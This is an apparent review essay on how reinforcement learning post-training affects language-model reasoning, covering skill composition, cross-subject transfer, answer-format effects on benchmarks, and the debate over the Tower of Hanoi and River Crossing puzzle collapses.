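In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) made training data by combining problems. Suppose one problem asks for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, and the answer is 7. A language model names this sum X, replaces the number 1 in a second problem with Y, and adds that Y is 6 less than X. Because Y equals 1, the answer to the second problem stays the same, but the model being trained has to solve the first problem to find it.

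The method helps when practice problems have become too easy for the model to learn from under GRPO. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems, the model soon solved about 75% of them on every attempt, leaving only about 3,000 useful for training. Chaining easy problems together makes them hard enough to use again.

Training on chained problems raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 23.3% to 27.3% with the same number of training problems. The score reached 30.5% with about 199,000 chains, and gradually lengthening the chains from one problem to three raised it to 37.9%. The AIME problems aren't artificial chains, so training on chains helped with ordinary mathematics. But the study doesn't show that the model learned a new kind of mathematics, because both training runs used the same source problems and the gain could come from keeping a long calculation accurate.

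Training on ordinary, unchained problems can also teach some chaining. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by 2.3 points on a set of competition problems and by 6.6 points on chained versions of them. Competition problems already have several dependent steps, unlike a single insertion into a list, so training on "single" problems differs between the two studies.

### The shape of a solution

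A longer chain may only require more repetitions of the same routine. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) therefore separates the length of a solution from its structure. It uses Countdown because every solution has an exact structure that can be drawn as a tree.

Suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 6 and the target is 24. One solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Its tree has a division at the top, with 6 in the left branch and 1 − 3 ÷ 4 in the right. Park and colleagues call this shape right-heavy because three of the four numbers are in the right branch. A solution like (A + B) × (C − D) is balanced, with two numbers in each branch.

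In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers, giving each kind of solution about the same weight. In one experiment, they removed every puzzle built on A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could already write such expressions, but it rarely used them for the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned when to use them, which fits the orchestration account.

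The models learned balanced shapes first and most reliably. Deeper, unbalanced shapes took longer, and right-heavy ones were usually the hardest. To write the right-heavy expression 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), for example, a model has to commit to dividing 6 before it has written the part that equals ¼. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. Models trained to imitate solutions learned the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty depends on the training method as well as the puzzles.

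### Known operations and new ones

Across these experiments, the models did best when they already had the operations and needed to order, repeat or join them in a new way. They did poorly when the test required an operation or idea they had never practiced. The rewrite-grammar experiment fits this pattern, since its shortcuts compressed rules the model had already learned.

But the new-method tests are stricter than a test of whether a model can learn a new method, because the old method earned every reward during training and the model first needed the new one in the test. In a separate experiment, Sun, Cao and colleagues let a model practise on problems it couldn't solve. The problems came from Manufactoria, a game in which the player designs a machine that sorts robots by the colours on their tape. The researchers invented a new text language for these designs, so no model could have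 seen solutions in it.

On one type of puzzle that involves building a machine, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each, so ordinary GRPO had no successes to reinforce. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its machine handled correctly. Once this partial credit had led to a few complete solutions, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the problems for about 450 more steps, then suddenly improved to nearly 100%.

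The machine designs resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have been expressing a known idea in an unfamiliar language. The model could also learn the puzzles without partial credit if it first practised recognising other colour patterns, but not if it first practised comparing numbers written in colours, a task of about equal difficulty. So even this success may have depended on reusing things the model had already learned.

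### Model size

The model that combined skills for the bouncing balls was smaller than the one that failed to in OMEGA (4 billion weights against 7 billion), so size alone doesn't explain the different results. But the smaller model came from a newer generation of Qwen models, which may have had better pretraining.

Larger models seem to handle difficult combinations better. The table shows how often Park and colleagues' trained models were correct when they used a four-number solution with a division at the top.

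| Shape | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions shrank from 16 points to 3. Performance on longer puzzles improved less. With 32 attempts each, the smallest model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number ones, compared with 75% and 45% for the largest.

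Xu and colleagues' method also raised average mathematics scores more in larger models, by 3.6 points at 4 billion weights and 14.3 points at 30 billion. The 14.3-point gain probably exaggerates the effect of size, because the 30-billion-weight model had scored well below the 14-billion one after ordinary GRPO. Much larger models still had trouble with some combinations of skills in 2025. For example, GPT-5, without special training, solved only about 30% of the easiest bouncing-ball problems with several containers.

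These results make small model size a plausible reason for failures on long or awkwardly structured combinations of skills. They don't show whether larger models would be better at finding new methods, because the training experiments on new methods used models with only 4 and 7 billion weights.

### Training length

The Manufactoria result shows that a short training run can be misleading. If the researchers had stopped 400 steps after the switch, they would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The bouncing-ball model's score also stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps before suddenly rising to about 70%. Some negative results elsewhere may come from stopping too early.

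Training length is a weaker explanation for the failures to find new methods, though. OMEGA's models had already made large gains on the practice problems, and the bouncing-ball model still failed on new dynamics after it suddenly improved. More practice would have kept rewarding the methods that already worked. The 30-point loss on matrix problems suggests that more practice could even make a model less likely to try another approach.

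Longer training may not help even when the practice problems require the new method and give partial credit. On a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, the model learned to pass slightly more test cases and then stopped improving. It never produced a complete solution.

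## Whether training in one subject improves others

The tests of combined skills used problems similar to the training problems. To find out whether training carries over to less similar problems, researchers can train a model only on mathematics and then test it on programming problems, science exams, logic puzzles, planning tasks and ordinary conversation.

If training in one subject taught general procedures, such as working through every case or checking a result against the conditions of the problem, scores should rise on code, science, logic and planning, as long as the model knows the necessary facts. Logic puzzles test this especially well because they require almost no factual knowledge. Performance in conversation should change little, since conversation rarely requires long reasoning.

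If reasoning models chain together learned heuristics, training in mathematics should help most on science questions that need algebra, less on code, and hardly at all on logic and planning. A habit that helps in mathematics could even make a model worse at conversation.

On the orchestration account, the effect of training on other subjects depends on the base model. Mathematics training can improve planning if the model could already take the steps of a plan but often failed to. The same training might not help another model, or might make it worse by making it more likely to take steps that the task doesn't need.

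### Where step-by-step answers helped in 2024

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared direct answers with prompted step-by-step answers from 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out the steps helped a lot in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, the two ways of answering were almost equally accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps such as arithmetic, which a dedicated solver program did better than the models.

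These results concern prompting, so they don't establish what training can do, but they give a reason to expect uneven transfer. If mathematics training mainly makes a model write out more steps, it should help on questions where writing out steps already helped, and do little for questions that depend on knowledge.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their scores outside mathematics, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained their own.

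The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO and another to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions that reached the correct answer. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
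| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, but by less than 3 points on medical questions, which depend heavily on knowledge. The copy trained by imitation improved in mathematics, science and planning but lost about a quarter of its programming score and much of its ability to follow instructions.

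Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. On this index, the reinforcement-learning copy scored about 80 for reasoning tasks outside mathematics. A second imitating copy, trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode off, scored about 740, mostly because its gain in mathematics was so small.

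The index also depends heavily on the planning test, where the base model's score of 10.7% makes the relative gain very large. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model on ACPBench and got 54.3%. After mathematics training, their copy scored 66.1%, very close to Huan and colleagues' 65.4%. If the starting score were 54.3%, the reinforcement-learning copy's index would fall from about 80 to about 14, and its planning gain would fall from 55 points to about 11.

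### How far each method moved the model

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changed the model. They recorded the numbers each layer produced before and after training, reduced them to the two directions in which they varied most, and calculated how far the average position had moved. On mathematics questions, the average moved 8.5 units in the copy trained by reinforcement learning, and 19.2 and 21.4 units in the two copies trained by imitation.

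They then compared the models' next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval for the reinforcement-learning copy, and 0.372 and 0.283 for the copy that imitated solutions written without the reasoning mode.

Huan and colleagues also measured which words training changed, by checking how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. In mathematics, the tokens that shifted most under reinforcement learning included "But" and "So", which mark turns in an argument. In one example, a user asked for help writing a resignation email, and 14 tokens changed rank in the response from the copy trained with reinforcement learning. The copy trained on reasoning traces had 158 changed tokens and repeatedly wrote "Wait" while planning the email.

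The orchestration account would predict a small number of changes at the turning points. But reinforcement learning strengthens text that the model already writes, so the trained model would tend to stay close to the base model whatever it learned. The distance moved inside the network doesn't explain the damage very well either. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average position moved 36.9 units under reinforcement learning and 38.2 in the copy trained on reasoning traces, although their IFEval scores differed by almost 28 points.

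### Knowing an answer and giving it in the right form

Many benchmark grading programs look for an answer in a particular place, such as between tags or after a fixed phrase. A base model that has never learned this convention can solve a problem and still get no credit. Any training that rewards answers the program can find may raise the model's scores in every subject.

The low scores after imitation are a clue to how much this matters. HaluEval questions take a "Yes" or "No" answer, so random guesses would be right about half the time, but the imitating copy scored 2.3%. Cheng and colleagues' imitating version of the same base model scored 0% on HaluEval and 0% on a set of science questions. Its score on the harder GPQA-Diamond science exam rose from 42.4% to 56.1%, so it is unlikely to have forgotten its science. The science set allowed 4,096 tokens for an answer and GPQA-Diamond allowed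 32,768, so the limit may have cut off long traces on the science set but not on GPQA-Diamond.

The same problem can inflate gains. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problems from the puzzle collection of that name and tested them on others. These are some of the changes, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | Change |
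|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | +29.1 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | +22.3 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | +21.8 |
| Logic | Cognition puzzles | 11.6 | +13.3 |
| Algebra | Algorithms | 13.5 | +7.2 |
| Algebra | ARC (grid puzzles) | 6.5 | −2.3 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | −0.8 |

The model trained on games almost doubled its score in algebra, although it learned little about games and soon stopped improving at them. Stojanovski and colleagues take their results as strong evidence of transferable reasoning, and suggest that games taught skills in satisfying constraints. But the reward included a bonus for correct formatting, which the models learned almost immediately, and better formatting seems at least as likely to explain the gain in algebra as a skill learned from games.

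Gains on established tests were smaller. After training on the collection's mathematical tasks, Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH and a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1. Each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. Before training, the base model solved 0.27% of Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. After training on any of the three subjects, it solved between 18% and 35%. The instruction-following version solved 31.5% before this training, so the base model was probably failing to present its answers properly.

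Training on competition mathematics raised the base model's score on HumanEval from 70% to 82% but lowered its score on MBPP from 65% to 39%. Both tests mostly involve writing short Python functions, so a real change in programming skill should have moved both scores in the same direction.

Li and colleagues then took models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where every character always lies or always tells the truth, and changed only the template, the standard text placed around each question. The instruction-following model solved 73.2% of MATH-500 problems with the template from its training and 1.8% with the usual Qwen template. The base version appeared to have lost 13 points on MBPP, but with the Qwen template it scored 64.4%, almost exactly its score before training.

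Training can raise scores on other tests just by teaching a model to answer in the right form, so gains are better evidence of improved reasoning on tests where the model already did so. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to find mathematical counterexamples that a program could check raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, where the base model already used the right format, accuracy rose only from 83% to 88%, and imitation alone brought no gain. The 5-point gain on GSM8K is more likely to reflect better reasoning than the larger gain on MATH-500, although GSM8K also had less room for improvement.

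### Why almost any training improves mathematics

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base under the same conditions, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the puzzle set contained 36 other kinds of task. The table shows the change on each test in percentage points.

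| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics raised accuracy on the logic puzzles only from 21% to 30%, while training on the puzzles raised it to 98%.

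Much of the apparent transfer to science may consist of the model starting to give answers that the program could read. The base model scored around 10% on GPQA, and 19.6% after mathematics training. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, so later training on any subject could bring out its mathematical ability, but included too little material in the logic and puzzle formats. They note that they didn't test this against other explanations. Their explanation fits the controlled pretraining experiments, in which reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a rare setting only if the pretraining data had included that setting.

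Other results also suggest that a Qwen model can improve at mathematics without being taught any mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with another model scoring the responses, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as mathematics training did. Earlier, Shao and colleagues' random rewards raised an older Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21 points, similar to the gains from unrelated subjects in Yang and colleagues' table. What these kinds of training have in common can't be a procedure found only in mathematics.

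Memorised test problems could also contribute to the gains. Qwen2.5-Math could recite many MATH-500 problems from their opening words. If Qwen3 has also memorised test problems, training that makes it answer more carefully would help it use what it remembers. Memorisation can't explain gains on freshly generated knights-and-knaves puzzles in the same way, and training on mathematics improved results on those puzzles only slightly.

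The pattern may also depend on the models and how researchers measure transfer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise found that training on mathematics helped every other subject tested, but training on other subjects left mathematics unchanged or made it slightly worse. Its figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary test scores.

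Scores in other subjects may also rise because the model learns to write longer working before answering. This could help wherever extra steps are useful, even if each step is no better than before. But length alone isn't enough. Huan and colleagues' copy trained on long reasoning traces scored below the base model in programming, while their reinforcement-learning copy scored above it. A fair test would be to prompt the base model to write equally long working before comparing scores.

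Yang and colleagues also trained models on one subject after another. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8% in science, compared with 38.3% for a model trained on science alone. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4% in science. If each subject only added general procedures to those already learned, the later mathematics training shouldn't have left the science score a third lower than training on science alone did. The mathematics training seems to have replaced habits the model needed for science questions.

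### The same training in two base models

Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 steps each on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, taken from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
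| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
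| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell, though some of the changes were tiny. If mathematics training taught the same procedure to any model, it should help both models with planning, so this result suggests that the starting model matters.

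A weakness of this comparison is that the models differ in much more than their preferences among reasoning steps. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model, so Qwen had more formatting to learn. Gemma also gained only 2 points on MATH-500, compared with Qwen's 12, so it had less improvement to carry over.

Both models improved most on CoQA, although it tests short questions about a passage rather than mathematics. CoQA's score falls when an answer contains extra words, so the gains may only show that mathematics training taught the models to stop sooner. On ToolUse, Qwen instead failed to stop soon enough after training. One task needed a single tool call to get facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made the call and stopped. Afterwards, it made the same call, then invented more of the exchange and repeated the call, which counted as a failure.

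The lower refusal scores show that training on a narrow subject can also unintentionally weaken safety behaviour. Huan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities therefore does not always hold. Their Qwen model gained slightly on IFEval, whereas Cheng and colleagues' model, trained from the same base model on largely the same data, lost nearly 7 points.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CodeContests score to 30.2%, but its scores on instruction following and refusals still fell. Cheng and colleagues also extended two Qwen runs from 200 to 350 steps to test whether curves fitted to the early results could predict the later ones. The curves predicted the later results well for mathematics and less well for programming and planning.

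### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

To see how mathematics training changed Qwen's solutions, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, before and after the training. A language model described the main strategy of each response and grouped responses that used the same one, and another model checked the groups. Replacing an exhaustive search with algebra counted as a new strategy, but different notation or an arithmetic error didn't.

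After training on mathematics, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. The base model used three strategies, while the trained model used only binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find a value. The training contained no programming problems, so mathematics practice changed how the model wrote programs.

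Yet 487 of the 3,840 trained responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question. One task was to find where a piece of text occurs close to another piece. All 16 base programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained programs used binary search.

The base model may already use these strategies, but rarely. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that the strategy won't appear in 16 responses. A second set of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% is hard to interpret without that comparison. The binary search programs are better evidence that training made the model favor a method it already knew than that it taught the model a new one, because the base model had used binary search on the other question.

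Training also increased the number of problems the models solved in BoxNet, a planning task from Reasoning Gym in which robots move coloured boxes to their targets. With 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen solved 34 of 100 problems before mathematics training and 51 afterwards, and its success rate on single attempts rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma went from solving 16 problems to solving 30, but its single-attempt success rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

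On one problem, the base Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts and the trained model succeeded in 749. Cheng and colleagues examined one response from each model. Both plans were in the correct format, so better formatting doesn't explain why the base model delivered only the red box while the trained model delivered all three boxes, including one that had to go through an intermediate square.

Coverage fell elsewhere, as it did in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. On a CodeContests problem with up to 100,000 numbers, the base Qwen model produced a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One correct program was fast enough because it sorted the numbers first. After training on both mathematics and code, the model's average score on CodeContests rose, but every attempt at this problem failed because the programs took too long.

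### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model of two separate choices. Given a problem, the language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then produces an answer using that strategy:

P(strategy and answer) = P(strategy) × P(answer, given the strategy)

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of strategies that earn rewards on the training problems. The change spreads to a new problem according to how similar the network's internal representations of the two problems are. With one training problem, each strategy's new weight on the new problem is

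old probability × (factor by which training changed its probability)^similarity

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose practice on a mathematics problem raises the probability of "check every case" from 20% to 80%, a factor of 4, and lowers that of "set up equations" from 80% to 20%, a factor of ¼. For a logic puzzle with a similarity of 0.5, the factors are the square roots of these, 2 and ½. If the model used to check cases on this puzzle 10% of the time, the new weights are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.9 × ½ = 0.45, and the probability of checking cases rises to 0.2 / 0.65, or about 31%.

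Mathematics training has helped if checking cases solves the puzzle, but if the puzzle needs equations, the training has reduced the chance that the model picks a good strategy from 90% to 69%. In both cases, the model may be able to carry out each strategy as well as before.

In the limit of long training with a very weak penalty for drifting from the base model, only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems remain, in the same proportions relative to one another as in the base model. Training then improves performance on a new problem if strategies that solve it make up a larger share of the remaining strategies than they did in the base model. If none of the remaining strategies works, the model appears to have forgotten how to solve the problem.

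In this theory, base models can react differently to identical training because they start out more likely to use different strategies and represent different problems as similar. Imitation is also riskier than reinforcement learning, because it preserves only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. If equations and case-checking both solve a training problem and the teacher uses equations, imitation eliminates case-checking, whereas reinforcement learning rewards both.

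The theory also explains how coverage can widen without new strategies, since a successful strategy that was too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts may become common enough to appear. Losing a successful strategy narrows coverage.

This is the orchestration account in mathematical form. Its main assumption is that the list of strategies is fixed from the start, which rules out reinforcement learning creating a new one. Cheng and colleagues show that reweighting is enough to produce gains and losses of the kind they observed, but not that reweighting was all that happened. They also didn't measure the similarities that would predict, before training, which tasks improve and which get worse. Without those measurements, the theory is consistent with a change in either direction.

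### What transfer would prove

A gain in an untrained subject means the training changed something both subjects use. For the gain to be evidence of a general procedure, the model should already give readable answers before training and have as much space to write out its working as it does afterward. The test problems should be newly generated, and a control model trained on unrelated material should gain less. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the gains in mathematics fail this last condition because mathematics scores improved after training on almost any material.

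Gemma's result on the box-moving problem meets more of these conditions than most other results, since a program generates the tasks and both plans examined were readable. But the trained model may only have become more likely to complete everything in the instructions. Although that would be a useful general habit, and perhaps a simple procedure, it wouldn't show that the model had learned how to plan from mathematics.

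If transfer passed all these checks, it would be evidence against the idea that the model had learned only narrow mathematical tricks, but it wouldn't show where the procedure came from. The base model might already have been able to work through cases in any subject but rarely did so. Reinforcement learning would then have made the model use a general procedure more often, rather than taught it a new one.

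A lack of transfer can also have more than one explanation. Mathematics training can't supply missing medical facts, and a model that already scores well has little left to gain. Neither explanation applies to the knights-and-knaves puzzles, which need almost no outside knowledge and on which Qwen could have improved by nearly 80 points. Mathematics training raised its score by only 9 points, so the training did not teach a widely usable method of deduction, at least to a model with 4 billion weights.

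## Puzzles of rising difficulty and puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Transfer tests check whether a model can still use a skill when the subject changes. With puzzles, researchers can instead keep the rules the same and increase only the size of the problem. A model that has learned a general procedure should keep solving the puzzle as it gets larger, apart from occasional slips, while one that relies on remembered patterns should fail beyond the sizes people usually write about.

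The most discussed example is the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with N disks on one of three pegs, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method is to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255 and 10 disks take 1,023.

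### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Every prompt stated the rules, and a simulator checked each move. A solution with even one wrong move was marked wrong.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 moves |
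| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

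The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both, even in pass@k comparisons with equal numbers of tokens, though the reasoning models reached that point at a larger puzzle size.

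The reasoning traces grew longer with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was close to collapse, then became shorter, although most were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize to larger planning problems.

The comparison between puzzles may be better evidence of learned heuristics than the collapse itself. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, typically going wrong around the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

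But the two puzzles also require different kinds of work. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction on every other turn, and on the turns in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Following this rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks, with no planning ahead. River Crossing has no such simple rule for three pairs, so a solver has to try crossings and check them against the safety condition.

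### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also added pseudocode for the recursive Tower of Hanoi method to the prompt. They expected this to help, because carrying out a method should take less work than finding one. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size.

One explanation is that the models already had the method. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list has 32,767 moves. There were few trials, and the result can't show that the models understood the recursion, because programs for this puzzle are standard textbook material. But if a model can already write out the method, giving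 it the method adds little, and the failure must lie in carrying it out.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that supplying an algorithm for the less familiar Checker Jumping puzzle had not helped either. But that algorithm is a poor test because it tries every possible slide and jump and backtracks at dead ends, so a solver following it still has to search at length for the right moves. The Tower of Hanoi is the fairer test because its pseudocode determines every move.

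### Output limits and early stopping

Lawsen argues that the apparent collapse comes mostly from the design of the experiment. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. This limit can't explain failures at 8 or 9 disks, where listing the moves takes only about 2,600 and 5,100 tokens. Lawsen accepts this in a revised version and instead attributes the failures to models stopping before they reach the limit, citing a replication in which a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

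This could also explain why traces became shorter on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 moves for 8 disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 moves for 10 disks. A model that merely stopped writing would have left a shorter list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the results.

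Randomly sampling tokens could also occasionally produce a bad move in a long list. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, so that it always picked the most likely token. R1 then failed completely at 8 disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it had solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and failed completely at 9. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause, but the test doesn't rule out small errors in the network's calculations, which remain at temperature zero.

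*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports that explanation. Models had to list the first moves of a 10-disk solution. The number of moves varied, and the disks were labelled in random order so that models couldn't copy a memorized answer. Accuracy collapsed on long lists, as it had in Apple's experiment, and the decline fitted a statistical model in which small random errors build up. The paper takes this as evidence that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning.

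A constant chance of error per move fits Apple's results less well. If "almost every time" means 95% success on 31 moves, the same error rate would give about 66% success on 255 moves, but Claude's accuracy at that length was close to zero. The chance of error per move must therefore rise as the puzzle grows. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet made more than 100 correct moves with 10. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, so those early moves were no harder. The difference may be due to chance, or the shorter traces on large puzzles may have left Claude with less written reasoning to rely on.

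### Unsolvable crossings

Lawsen's most damaging objection is that the original experiment included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that their models mostly failed from three pairs on, where a solution exists. The collapse therefore remains for the models they tested.

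*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on only solvable cases. The model easily solved the small puzzles with a two-person boat and had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs.

Solving the 100-pair puzzle is less impressive than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the other 99 across one pair at a time. This requires 197 crossings but only two repeated moves. The puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat is much shorter but has very few valid routes. The model could write a long list of moves correctly when a simple routine was enough, but had more trouble when each crossing required a careful choice. Because size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, a collapse at a certain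 size is weaker evidence that a model has reached the limit of its reasoning.

### Solving the tower a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether Gemini could solve the Tower of Hanoi more reliably with shorter answers. They asked it for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 disks, in 10 trials at each size. They conclude that output length was not the real obstacle.

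This result is evidence that output limits aren't the whole explanation, but it isn't evidence against the build-up of errors, since every move in the sequence still had to be right. Restarting from the middle also makes the task harder, because the model has to work out how far through the solution it is. When two copies of Gemini took turns instead, they began to struggle at four disks, usually making legal moves but moving in loops.

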